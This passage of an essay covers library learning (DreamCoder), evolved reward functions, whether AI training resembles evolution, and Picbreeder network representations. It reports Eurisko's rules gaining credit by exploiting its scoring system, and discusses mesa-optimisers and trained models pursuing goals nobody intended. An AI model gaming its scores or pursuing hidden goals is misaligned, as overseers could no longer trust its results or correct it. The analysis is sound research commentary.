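In the abstraction phase, it looks for pieces that its solutions have in common and adds them to its library as new primitives. The common piece may not be visible in the programs as written. One solution might double every number in a list, and another might subtract one from every number. Rewritten in the right way, both contain an operation that programmers call "map", which does something to each item of a list. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the two programs within the limits Ellis and colleagues set, and they devised a compact data structure that lets the system search all of them in minutes. DreamCoder keeps the pieces that most reduce the sum

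length of the library + total length of the solutions, rewritten with the library.

In the dreaming phase, it assembles random programs from the library, runs them to create practice problems, and solves those problems. It then trains the neural network on equal parts of these problems and real tasks it has solved. The difficulty of the search grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of primitives worth considering at each step and depth is the length of the program. The two sleep phases complement each other because a larger library reduces depth but increases breadth, and the trained network reduces breadth again.

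DreamCoder built a library of about twenty routines from 109 training tasks on lists. It learned to filter a list, used filtering to find the largest number, used that to find the *n*th largest, and then sorted lists by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. The sorting program calls five routines, and the system found it in less than ten minutes of search. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would have needed more than 10⁷² years to find it in that form. They state that the original primitives could express the long version from the start.

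Other results follow the same pattern. On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. Under the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%, against 82.4% for the best competitor. In another experiment, it started with arithmetic and a few list operations and tried to find 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. After eight cycles, it had found 93% of them. It had first built operations on vectors, then a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrical force. In a further experiment, it started with a small part of the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and was given twenty introductory exercises. In five days on 64 processors, it reinvented much of the standard toolkit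 of functional programming.

The physics result is easy to overrate because DreamCoder did not have to select which quantities were worth measuring. The equations came from revision sheets for American examinations, and DreamCoder received numbers that already obeyed each of them. It added an inverse-square pattern to its library because the people who chose the tasks had included more than one inverse-square law.

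Even so, the library helped the system solve new problems. Ellis and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked the abstraction phase or the neural network, and with other program learners. On drawing pictures and building block towers, no alternative solved more than 60% of the problems it had not seen before, while the full system solved nearly all of them. A version that stored each complete solution as a new primitive, without looking for shared parts, also did worse than the full system, so the advantage did not come from storing past solutions alone.

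Researchers have since improved most parts of the method. *VeriBase* (2026), a paper on verifying software, reviews several successors. Stitch finds shared fragments more efficiently. LILO combines Stitch with a language model that helps write the programs, and it also documents the routines in its library. LEGO-Prover and DreamProver apply the idea to mathematics by storing proven lemmas for later proofs. The original cycle can compress only the solutions it happens to have found, so *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) presents a method that searches instead for a library in which every task has some solution. The original kind of library learning has had partial success as a theory of human learning. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which it matched people's reuse of concepts only after researchers added other biases, such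 as a preference for efficient movements.

### When a new primitive is worth keeping

Cao and Yang give two conditions for a useful primitive: a net saving in length (amortised compression) and the ability to solve a new task (feasibility extension). These conditions explain why DreamCoder's method works.

Suppose a drawing machine has ten commands and enough time to test 2 million programs, shortest first. There are 1,111,110 programs of up to six commands, so it can find any six-command drawing. It could test less than a tenth of the ten million programs with seven. The machine has solved nine different drawings with six commands each, 54 commands in all. Each program contains the same three-command sequence, which draws a corner, and three other commands.

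If the machine stores the sequence as an eleventh command, each program shrinks to four commands. The nine programs take 36 commands and the definition takes three, for a total of 39. Since 39 is less than 54, the new command satisfies the first condition.

A tenth drawing needs three corners and three other commands, which makes twelve of the original commands. The machine would have to test more than 111 billion shorter programs before reaching those of length twelve. With the corner command, the drawing takes six commands. The larger vocabulary allows 1,948,716 programs of up to six commands, so the machine is certain to find one that produces the drawing within its budget, and the second condition also holds.

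A command that drew the whole tenth picture would also have let the machine find a program for that picture. But its definition would be twelve commands long, and it would not shorten the programs for the other nine drawings. The first condition excludes such shortcuts. New commands also enlarge the search. If the machine added a useless twelfth command, there would be 3,257,436 programs of up to six commands, and its budget would cover only about 58% of those with exactly six. It could then miss drawings that it used to find. DreamCoder has the same problem, and relies on its neural network to pass over routines that are unlikely to help.

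Cao and Yang's formula for the first condition needs a small repair. It assigns infinite length to any task the learner cannot solve within the budget, so one such task makes the family's total length infinite before the new primitive is added. A primitive that makes every task in the family solvable within the budget then meets the condition no matter how long its definition is, and one that leaves any task unsolved fails even if it greatly shortens the others. The condition makes better sense if it counts savings only on tasks that the learner could already solve, as with the nine drawings.

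A more serious limitation of compression is that it measures a primitive's usefulness only for problems the learner has already encountered. If only one of the nine drawings had contained a corner, storing the sequence would have saved two commands but added three. The machine would have discarded it and been unable to produce the tenth drawing. This is a mild case of what Cao and Yang call the verifier gap, the difficulty of judging a new primitive when its value will appear only in later use. More examples would solve the machine's problem, but they would not solve the problem of judging a concept like entropy in advance.

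Cao and Yang rank systems from level 0 to level 3. They put DreamCoder at level 2 because it extends its own vocabulary but people supply the tests. A level 3 system would also revise its standards for judging new concepts, and Cao and Yang know of no clear example.

Two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat show how a learner that adds to its own concepts can go wrong. His Automated Mathematician, from 1976, searched for interesting mathematical concepts by changing small Lisp programs, and it seemed remarkably inventive. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that much of this was due to Lisp, in which random changes to short programs often happened to produce meaningful mathematics. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise the rules by which it judged what was worth pursuing. Cao and Yang recount that some of its rules gained credit by exploiting the scoring system. A system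 that can alter its own test may therefore learn to pass it without having any good concepts, although a fixed test may reject concepts that are good.

Cao and Yang suggest using rough substitutes for the missing standard, such as how quickly a concept is improving compression, and correcting them when real results arrive. They also propose running many explorers so that some keep concepts with no present use. Evolution does this by accident, since no process had to judge in advance that water in a fish's lung was worth keeping.

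### Short rules and surprising results

Hegelich and colleagues prove a bound on the information in a closed deterministic system's history, which seems to imply that none of this produces anything new. If DreamCoder's programmers fix the random seed, its random choices come from a fixed computable procedure. Its library after any number of cycles then has a description barely longer than the original code, the tasks and the seed. This measure does not distinguish ten minutes of search from 10⁷² years.

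Whether the bound also applies to biological evolution depends on physics, not on reproduction or natural selection. In a genome of three billion letters, each letter can change to any of three others, so there are nine billion possible single-letter mutations, and recording which one occurred takes about 33 bits. If mutations are truly random, those bits do not follow from any earlier state, and the description of life's history grows with each mutation. If apparent chance in nature is instead the output of a short hidden program, the bound applies to evolution too. Hegelich and colleagues discuss this possibility, drawing on the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A short program with a pseudorandom generator could produce a history that looks endlessly new to observers inside it, even though the total information never exceeds the bound.

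Real randomness also raises the bound for machines, by one bit for every random bit the system uses. A developer who attaches a physical noise source can therefore add eight billion bits with a single gigabyte of noise, but the learner would not thereby acquire eight billion bits' worth of concepts. Randomness provides variants, and it matters a great deal which ones the process keeps. Hegelich and colleagues make a similar point about programs that list every possibility. A program that prints every DNA sequence needs almost no information because it rejects nothing. Picking out the genome of one particular fish from its output would, in most cases, take about as much information as describing that genome. The environment helps select variants in evolution, as the data and the loss do in training.

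AlphaZero shows that a system can surprise people without exceeding the bound. DeepMind's program learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Because the rules of Go are short, a short program could in principle find the best move in any position by checking every possible continuation. No computer could ever finish that search, because Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. AlphaZero instead played millions of games and adjusted a network that estimates which positions are winning and which moves are worth examining.

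Strong chess players found AlphaZero's style unfamiliar. It would give up a piece for pressure that helped it only much later, and it often pushed the pawn on the edge of the board towards the opposing king. People had known the rules for centuries but had not worked out the value of playing this way, because they have limited computing power, like the learners that epiplexity assumes. The goal of winning did not change, so AlphaZero clearly gained new skill, and at most new instrumental goals. It is harder to say whether a closed system can keep improving in this way without a check as reliable as the rules of Go, and this question comes up again with language models.

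### Searching for a better space to search

Margaret Boden, a pioneer in the study of creativity and computers, distinguished exploring a space of ideas from transforming it. A composer who writes another tune in a familiar key is exploring the space, while one who gives up keys is transforming it by changing what music can be written. Cao and Yang similarly distinguish searching within a frame from changing the frame.

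The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins formalized Boden's ideas and found the distinction between exploring a space and changing it less fundamental than it looks. A system that changes its space by following a rule is exploring a larger space, whose members are the spaces it could move to. DreamCoder does this when it chooses its library from a set of possible libraries, which it scores by a method its designers specified in advance. The same argument applies to Cao and Yang's own scheme, which represents a change of frame as an operation that turns one set of concepts into the next. If a fixed rule chooses the operations, then the rule, the operations and the starting concepts together define a space of frames.

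Wiggins's point is correct, and it is close to Fodor's, except that it concerns spaces rather than concepts. It also applies to evolution, to the extent that evolution follows fixed laws. If "closed" describes everything that follows rules, then calling training closed cannot explain why evolution would produce new goals and training would not.

Changing the space can still make the search shorter. The drawing machine has only 1,000 possible three-command sequences to store. Even with no guidance about which to choose, it could try each in turn as an eleventh command, testing every program of up to six commands each time. It would be certain to find the tenth drawing after fewer than 2 billion tests, whereas in its original vocabulary it would need more than 111 billion. Searching vocabularies and programs together is formally a search of a larger space, but here it takes less than a fiftieth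 as many tests.

### From new concepts to new goals

People supply DreamCoder's tasks, so its growing library mostly gives it new ways to reach their goals. The dreaming phase is a partial exception because the system makes up its own tasks in it. Before training, the drawings it invents are mostly simple line segments. After twenty cycles, they combine shapes and symmetries from its library in ways that none of its training tasks did. The original commands could express all of these drawings, but combining those commands at random would almost never have produced them. A larger vocabulary therefore changes which tasks a system is likely to generate, and this matters more for agents that write their goals as programs. DreamCoder picks its dreams at random, with no preference among them, and solves them only to train its network.

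*Open-Ended Learning*, a proposal for robots, connects concepts to goals more directly. The robot starts with raw sensor readings and motor commands, and has to build its own descriptions of situations and its own actions. The proposal defines an action as a way of behaving combined with a test for success and a time limit. A robot that learns to stand a cup upright would therefore also acquire a test for upright cups, and could use the action as part of a more complicated one, such as laying a table. Each new action includes a goal, which the robot may define in terms that its designers never wrote down.

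The proposal leaves the other two closures partly in place. The robot's initial sensors and motors limit what it can find out, so a robot with no sense of force would have the same trouble with weight as the toy learner. The reward for each task comes from outside, although the robot also has drives that make it explore when there is no reward. *Open-Ended Learning* presents a framework and lists unsolved problems, but doesn't report a working robot. One of those problems is that a robot that begins with only raw readings and motor commands may rarely come across a reward, and would then have little basis for deciding which new concepts to keep.

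## Evolved reward functions and the goals learned under them

Unlike the robot in *Open-Ended Learning*, an animal produces its own rewards. A hungry rat enjoys eating because of how its nervous system responds to food, and it inherited that response from ancestors that ate well enough to have offspring.

Two processes therefore shape what an animal aims at. Over many generations, natural selection shapes its reward function, the rule that determines how rewarding or unpleasant each situation is. Within a single life, learning shapes how the animal responds to those rewards. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) gives the example of pain. Many things that damage an animal also hurt, so it learns to avoid them without knowing how they affect its chances of reproducing. According to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), an animal can also learn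 to find new things rewarding if they predict a built-in reward, which is why a dog might get excited at the rattle of its food tin.

Contraception is the standard example of how far the resulting goals can depart from fitness. Sex used to lead to children often enough for natural selection to favour people who wanted it. But people inherited a desire for sex, not a desire to leave copies of their genes, since nobody had the idea of genes until recently. Condoms later let people satisfy the same desire without having children. Evolution had produced creatures that pursue sex, a means to reproduction, as an end. This is a new final goal, which the examples of swim bladders and middle ears did not provide.

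### Creatures that inherit their values

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could work with natural selection as its only feedback. Their simulated creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls and carnivores. Each creature has two small neural networks. The action network chooses the creature's moves and changes as the creature learns. The evaluation network receives the same information and outputs one number for how good the creature's situation is. A creature inherits its evaluation network, with occasional mutations, and keeps it unchanged for life.

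After each move, the creature compares its new evaluation with the previous one. Learning makes that move more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rose, and less likely if it fell. If a creature inherits an evaluation network that gives nearby plants a positive weight, walking towards a plant raises its evaluation, so it learns to approach plants and eats. A mutant with a negative weight learns just as readily to avoid plants, so it starves.

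Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with only one, but they published no averages or statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps a run. They also tested creatures controlled by short lists of soft if-then rules instead of neural networks. The figures are the average number of steps before the last creature died.

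| Version | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed networks) | 905 | not run |

Creatures with both evolution and learning did best in both columns, as Ackley and Littman had found. However, the neural creatures that only learned survived just 60 or so fewer steps than those with both, even though they inherited nothing and so selection had not shaped what they valued. Neural creatures with evolution alone did worse than creatures that wandered at random, which lasted 864 steps. The rerun is therefore fairly weak evidence that evolved values are useful, although the 2,000-step limit that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo set because of their hardware probably gave selection too little time to have much effect.

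Replacing the networks with rule lists gained about 200 steps, more than three times as much as adding evolution did. The form people chose for the creatures' minds therefore mattered more than anything selection found within it. The form also limits what a creature can value. A neural creature's evaluation network has a single layer, so it adds up its inputs with fixed weights. If getting closer to a plant counts as an improvement when the creature is starving, it also does when the creature is full, other things being equal. No mutation of those weights could produce a creature that values plants only when it is hungry.

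### A reward for drinking where only eating counts

Singh and colleagues make the relation between the two levels exact. Let *F*(*h*) be the fitness an agent earns over its whole life history *h*. The agent learns from a reward function *r*, and never from *F* itself. The best reward function, *r\**, is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average, over a given range of environments:

*r\** = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

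Singh and colleagues tested whether fitness itself is the best reward, using an agent on a six-by-six grid. During each life, food stays in one corner and water in another, but these corners vary between lives. The agent gains one point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry, and eating prevents hunger for one step. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step.

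They let the reward depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, and tried 3,240 different ways of assigning numbers to the four combinations. The best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. That row penalises thirst by 0.04, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered because an agent that found relief from thirst too rewarding kept drinking and ate too little.

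Singh and colleagues used Q-learning, which is certain to find the best behaviour given unlimited experience, so an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually learn to drink. But their agents had only 75,000 steps, and the connection between drinking and eating is hard to discover. The food and water corners are at least five moves apart, and thirst has a 10% chance of returning on each move. Even on the shortest route, it returns before the agent reaches the food about four times in ten (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). A penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile immediately, before the agent has learned that drinking lets it eat.

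So the extra drive compensates for the limits of the learner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, treat this as a design problem, in which a designer selects an agent's internal goals so that the agent serves the designer's own. Animals meet all three conditions under which, according to *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, looking for a different reward may be especially useful: their environments vary, their environments change over time, and their lives are short.

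In a second experiment, the food was inside two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized the agent less for being hungry beside a half-open box than for being hungry otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives learning to open boxes, so they could already do it when the food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

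During those first 10,000 steps, the agent's reward favoured opening boxes for its own sake. Doing so would help fitness later, but the agent had never experienced anything that opening a box could get it. Curiosity and play in animals may have the same origin, and the desire for sex certainly fits the pattern. The outer process selects a reward for something because of what it leads to, and the learner then pursues that thing whether or not it has that result.

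These agents have new rewards but may not have new goals. What an agent learns in the thirst experiment is a table of 864 numbers, one for each combination of square, hunger, thirst and action (36 × 4 × 6). The table has no entry for water itself. If someone moved the water halfway through the agent's life, the agent would keep visiting the old corner until it had relearned the table, much like the rat that can only repeat the same turns. An animal also needs a concept of water to want it and to look for it in a new place when the usual one is dry. Evolution may provide some such concepts, but a person who wants to restore a steam engine must have learned what one is. So evolution supplies what animals find rewarding, but many of their goals form only when learning supplies something to aim at.

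### Finding rewards without natural selection

Singh and colleagues listed 3,240 possible reward functions and tested each one, rather than simulating evolution. Whatever makes the possibilities of biological evolution impossible to list therefore had no part in the result. The search also contributed little information, since picking one reward function from the list takes fewer than 12 bits. The researchers supplied everything else about the agent and its world.

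Gradient descent can find rewards too. It has to work out how a change in the reward changes the learner, and how the change in the learner changes its fitness. Take a learner with a single parameter *w*, which starts at 0 and takes one learning step, of half the reward's strength *r*, so that *w* = 0.5*r*. Suppose that fitness is highest when *w* is 2:

F = −(*w* − 2)²

dF/d*r* = dF/d*w* × d*w*/d*r* = −2(*w* − 2) × 0.5 = 2 − *w*

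If *r* starts at 0, the slope is 2. Moving *r* by half the slope each time takes it to 1, then 1.75, and on towards 4. When *r* is 4, a single learning step takes *w* to 2. The outer procedure gets the learner to 2 by adjusting only the reward, so the learner is never given 2 as a target.

Real learners take thousands of steps, and the same calculation has to run back through all of them. In Singh and colleagues' two worlds, gradient methods that started from random reward functions have found others competitive with those found by exhaustive search. Zheng and colleagues (2020) used gradients to train a neural network as the reward function, with the agent's success over its whole lifetime as the outer score. The learned rewards encouraged agents to explore and still worked in different kinds of agent.

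This is strong evidence against the idea that only an open process like evolution can produce final goals that differ from its own standard of success. A search over a short list can select a drive for something its score doesn't measure, and so can gradient descent on a fixed score. Both need only a second level, at which an agent learns from a reward instead of from the score. The drive for water follows from the score, the worlds and the list of candidates, as premise 2 requires, even though nobody wrote "water is good" into any of them.

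People also set limits in advance on which rewards could appear. In the thirst experiment, the reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so no search could have found a reward for visiting new squares. In the box experiment, Singh and colleagues also let it depend on the state of the boxes, and the search found a reward for opening boxes without anyone specifying it. Ackley and Littman's creatures had no outer score, only rules about energy, injury and reproduction, and in the 2026 version they had 28 inputs, covering what was nearby and the state of their own bodies. They could come to value a plant to the north, but not one particular creature, because none of the inputs distinguished one creature from another.

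### Whether AI training resembles evolution

Evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception, and training might similarly produce AI systems with goals of their own. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a trained model a mesa-optimiser if it searches for actions that score well on an internal objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, uses the comparison with evolution to explain why an AI would have dangerous aims. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* explains his analogy, in which genes correspond to a network's weights and the ancestral environment corresponds to the training data. On this account, a model that developers reward for being helpful may come to value something that merely coincided with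 helpfulness during training. In new circumstances, or with greater intelligence, it may find a way to get that thing without being helpful.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks this analogy pairs the wrong things. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and learning within a single lifetime to training.

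| In nature | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The engineers' work |
| Genome | The network's weights | The code for the learner and its reward |
| Learning within a life | Whatever the finished model does as it runs | Training |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | The model's outputs | The trained model's behaviour |

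Byrnes expects people to go on designing learning algorithms themselves. Automated search is good at producing things that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as an image classifier, which can run thousands of times a second but has to capture what trucks look like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so testing millions of variants takes a great deal of computation, and its principles are simple enough for people to work out. David Chalmers did use simulated evolution to produce learning rules for single-layer networks, including one called the delta rule. But people already knew the delta rule, and single-layer networks are among the quickest learners to test.

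Byrnes may well be right about how people will build AI, but his comparison doesn't remove the problem that contraception illustrates. If engineers take the place of natural selection, what they want from the system takes the place of fitness, and the reward they write may not match it. Sorg and colleagues start from this separation between the designer's goals and the agent's. Byrnes himself says that both pictures involve very difficult problems with the resulting system's goals, and that he has no idea which would be safer.

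Quintin Pope raises a different objection. In most species, what an animal learned is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to its young. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, assuming two a second, while evolution makes one. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, human abilities could therefore grow about 100,000 times faster than evolution alone would have allowed. Pope argues that this doesn't support the prediction of a similar sudden leap in AI, because developers don't run billions of learning steps and then discard the results before making a single change to the design. They therefore can't get the same sudden gain by starting to keep those results.

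Pope applies the same reasoning to goals. People who use contraception were born in the modern world and learned their values there, not on the savannah. He concludes that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, and that the difference in their behaviour is not an example of a trained system going wrong in a new setting.

This is right about what people learn, but the reward system they learn from came from the older environment. In the box experiment, Singh and colleagues selected a reward for opening boxes in worlds where boxes contained food. If a newborn agent were given that reward in a world where food lay on open ground and every box was empty, its learning would be a fresh training run, as Pope says, but it would still find boxes attractive. Contraception is therefore decent evidence about what can happen when a reward chosen in one setting trains a new learner in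 another. It is much weaker evidence about a base model, because gradient descent adjusts the model directly to predict text, with no inherited reward in between. Developers reintroduce an intermediate reward when they first train a reward function and then train a model to satisfy it.

The unfinished post gives a further reason to think that trained networks will not contain optimisers. An optimiser works in a loop, proposing and testing one option after another. Brains can run loops easily because genes build neurons that fire repeatedly. The networks behind current language models use each weight only once on each pass, so every round of a loop within a pass would need its own set of weights. But a loop can also run through the text, because a language model writes its answer a piece at a time and runs the whole network again for each piece, with its own earlier words as input. The post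 also treats gradient descent as improving one parameter at a time, when it changes them all together. It mentions that researchers have already found a variant of gradient descent inside a simplified one-layer network.

The post's more hopeful claim is that a language model's values should be predictable from its training data and relatively easy to steer. If true, this would seriously challenge Yudkowsky's view that the values are strange and hard to foresee. But the post breaks off before the section meant to argue for it, and its introduction already includes cases that fit the claim poorly, such as the misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

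Pope makes a related claim, that current models get their values much more from their data than from their architecture or training settings. He would not expect changing the optimiser, for instance, to make much difference to how nice a language model is. He presents no experiment to show this. It is also a weaker claim, because the data could matter most without anyone being able to predict the model's values from them. Similarly, the rules of the thirst experiment determined the best reward, but Singh and colleagues still had to run the search to find it. Pope himself expects the longer-term effects of training new models on older models' output to be less predictable. Researchers have since measured cases in which trained networks pursued goals that nobody intended, and these cases are better evidence about AI training than anything that happened to humans.

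## Picbreeder: the same image found by open-ended search and by gradient descent

According to premise 2, the family of functions, the data and the score determine everything in a trained system. Two small neural networks that draw the same skull provide a test of this premise. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred one of them by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked. Researchers produced the other by training a network to copy the finished picture. The two networks draw the skull in very different ways.

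### Breeding a picture

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, let people breed pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The site then produced 15 more by mutating the parents, and by mixing them if there were several. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and anyone could continue breeding from it. Nobody set a target for the whole process, and visitors often changed course when something unexpected turned up.

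Each picture came from its own neural network. For every point in the picture, the network receives the horizontal position *x*, the vertical position *y* and the distance from the centre, and it outputs a colour. In between are hidden units. Each one adds up its inputs, multiplied by adjustable weights, and applies a simple function to the total. One of the available functions is a bell-shaped curve:

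G(*x*) = 2e^(−*x*²) − 1

The curve has the same value at *x* and −*x* (about 0.56 at both 0.5 and −0.5, for example), so a unit that applies it to the horizontal position produces a pattern whose left half mirrors its right half. Any later unit that depends on *x* only through this unit also produces a symmetrical pattern.

The networks started small and grew over the generations, because mutations added units and connections as well as changing the weights. If a network acquired symmetry early, everything its descendants added could therefore inherit that symmetry.

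### Two networks, one skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the skull network from Picbreeder with one produced by gradient descent. They first had to rewrite the evolved network, whose irregular connections jumped between distant units. When they gave this wiring random weights and trained it to draw the skull, all three attempts got stuck. So they sorted the units into layers, each receiving input only from the one before. Where a connection had skipped layers, they added units that pass a value along unchanged. The layered network performs exactly the same computation as the evolved one.

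They then gave this layered design new random weights and trained it on the 65,536 pixels of the Picbreeder skull, using the mean squared error between the network's colours and the target's as the loss. After 100,000 steps, its image was effectively identical to the original.

A hidden unit outputs one number for each point in the picture, so Kumar and colleagues could display every unit as its own picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Some units correspond to the outline of the skull, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the network trained by gradient descent, the units show irregular patterns, and left-right symmetry doesn't appear until the final output.

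Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opens the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways and usually breaks its symmetry. The examples in the paper are hand-picked, but the researchers published the full set for readers to check. Networks for a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained version, weights that change the apple's size tend to change the stem as well.

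Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. The network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places (fractured), and features that should vary independently change together (entangled). The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They hypothesise that deep learning aimed at a specific objective tends to produce the fractured, entangled kind.

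The absolute-value function, *y* = |*x*|, which Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use as their simplest case, makes the difference easy to see. Let *r*(*z*) be *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Here are two ways to compute the function:

- unified: *y* = *k*[*r*(*x*) + *r*(−*x*)], with *k* = 1
- fractured: *y* = *a* *r*(*x*) + *b* *r*(−*x*), with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1

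Both give the right answer for every *x*. But raising *k* to 1.2 makes both sides of the graph steeper and keeps the function symmetrical, while raising *a* to 1.2 makes only the right side steeper. The fractured version has no single weight that controls both slopes, so it is symmetrical only because two numbers happen to match.

A network can spread a feature across several units, so the trained skull network might still have order that single units don't reveal. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by finding the combinations of units that account for most of the variation in each layer. These looked slightly more orderly than the single units, but far less orderly than the evolved network. Varying random combinations of weights also changed the evolved network's image coherently and the trained network's incoherently. Networks that used only *r*, a standard function in deep learning,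 were fractured too, so the problem isn't limited to Picbreeder's unusual mix of functions.

### What the pixels leave open

The two skull networks belong to the same family because they share one layered design and differ only in their weights. They also fit the same pixels almost equally well. Premise 2 is therefore false as stated, because family, data and score do not determine how a network is organised internally.

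A defender of the argument can repair the premise by adding the starting weights and the training procedure to the list. But this makes it even less plausible that designers supplied the result, since someone who picks a random starting point doesn't know what hidden patterns training will produce from it.

The comparison also shows that something about the search or its target, rather than the closed family, made the difference. Kumar and colleagues built the layered design so that it could express the orderly version of the skull, but gradient descent, starting from random weights and aiming directly for the picture, did not reach that version.

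Gradient descent itself may not be the cause of the fracture. Kumar and colleagues use the phrase "conventional SGD" (stochastic gradient descent) for training a fixed design towards a single target, and they say that other uses of gradient descent might avoid the problem. They also expect evolutionary algorithms that aim at a fixed objective to produce fractured networks. Their evidence comes from *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, in which Woolley and Stanley gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm finished Picbreeder images as targets, with no people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests fracture but doesn't establish it.

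### Too many differences at once

The skull comparison has a serious weakness as an experiment on open-endedness, because the two systems differed in several ways at once. Picbreeder's networks grew, and they were selected by visitors who each applied a different standard of success and already knew what faces look like. The trained network had a fixed design and a fixed loss.

The visitors' choices conveyed little information but had more influence than that suggests, because they indicated which regularities were worth keeping. Picking one picture out of 15 conveys just under four bits, so 100 choices convey fewer than 400. The trained network's target contained 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel. People tend to find symmetry attractive, and a Picbreeder site advises users to look for regularities and to consider starting from a symmetrical picture even if they don't like it. In the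 skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull.

Visitors saw a set of mutants in every round, though never the hidden units. A network whose mutants were mostly noise gave them little to choose from. Lehman and Stanley therefore think that Picbreeder favoured networks in which small changes produce variations that people find interesting. If so, varying the weights tests the evolved networks on something very close to what people selected them for. The trained network's loss did not depend on what would happen if its weights changed.

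The training data were also extremely limited. A network trained on one skull gets no examples of skulls with open mouths, and nothing in the data leads it to represent the mouth separately. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually unifies their symmetry or just accumulates more fragments. Even a unified network could learn any one of several regularities that fit the data. Lehman and Stanley point out that the values of |*x*| between −1 and 1 also fit a repeating triangular wave, which is just as orderly but differs from |*x*| everywhere outside that range.

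### Vision-language models in place of people

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which take images as well as text, replaced the site's visitors. The researchers mostly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model chose either a published picture or a fresh random set to breed from, then selected parents from 15 pictures at a time. After 20 generations, it had to publish one picture. Separate copies of the model rated the published pictures. Each run had 2,000 sessions, with ten running in parallel, and the researchers repeated each version of the experiment six times.

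They also tried giving the model personalities, such as a bored teenager or someone looking for the yellow of a lemon rind. The table compares the resulting collections with the human one. The first score measures how well a collection covers a list of 1,824 common objects. The other two measure how much its pictures vary in appearance and in what they seem to depict.

| Who chose | Common objects | Variety of appearance | Variety of subject |
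|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model, standard version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The standard version depicted common objects almost as well as people did, but its variety was barely better than chance. It tended to publish dozens of slight variations on the same few forms. With 1,000 personalities, the model slightly exceeded the human score for variety of subject, but 10–20% of those collections consisted of noisy patterns that depicted nothing recognisable. The scores therefore somewhat overstate the replication's success. Earle and colleagues found the human collection more evocative and diverse. In one human lineage they traced, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car. A model reached its own car in smaller steps, through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood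 ornament.

Earle and colleagues then examined the network behind a skull that had emerged in one of their runs, and showed what happened when they varied the weights that affected the picture most. Even these weights changed the picture fairly smoothly, and the results still mostly looked like skulls, but no weight cleanly opened the mouth or closed an eye. The network was less fractured than the one Kumar and colleagues had trained, but less neatly factored than the one people had bred.

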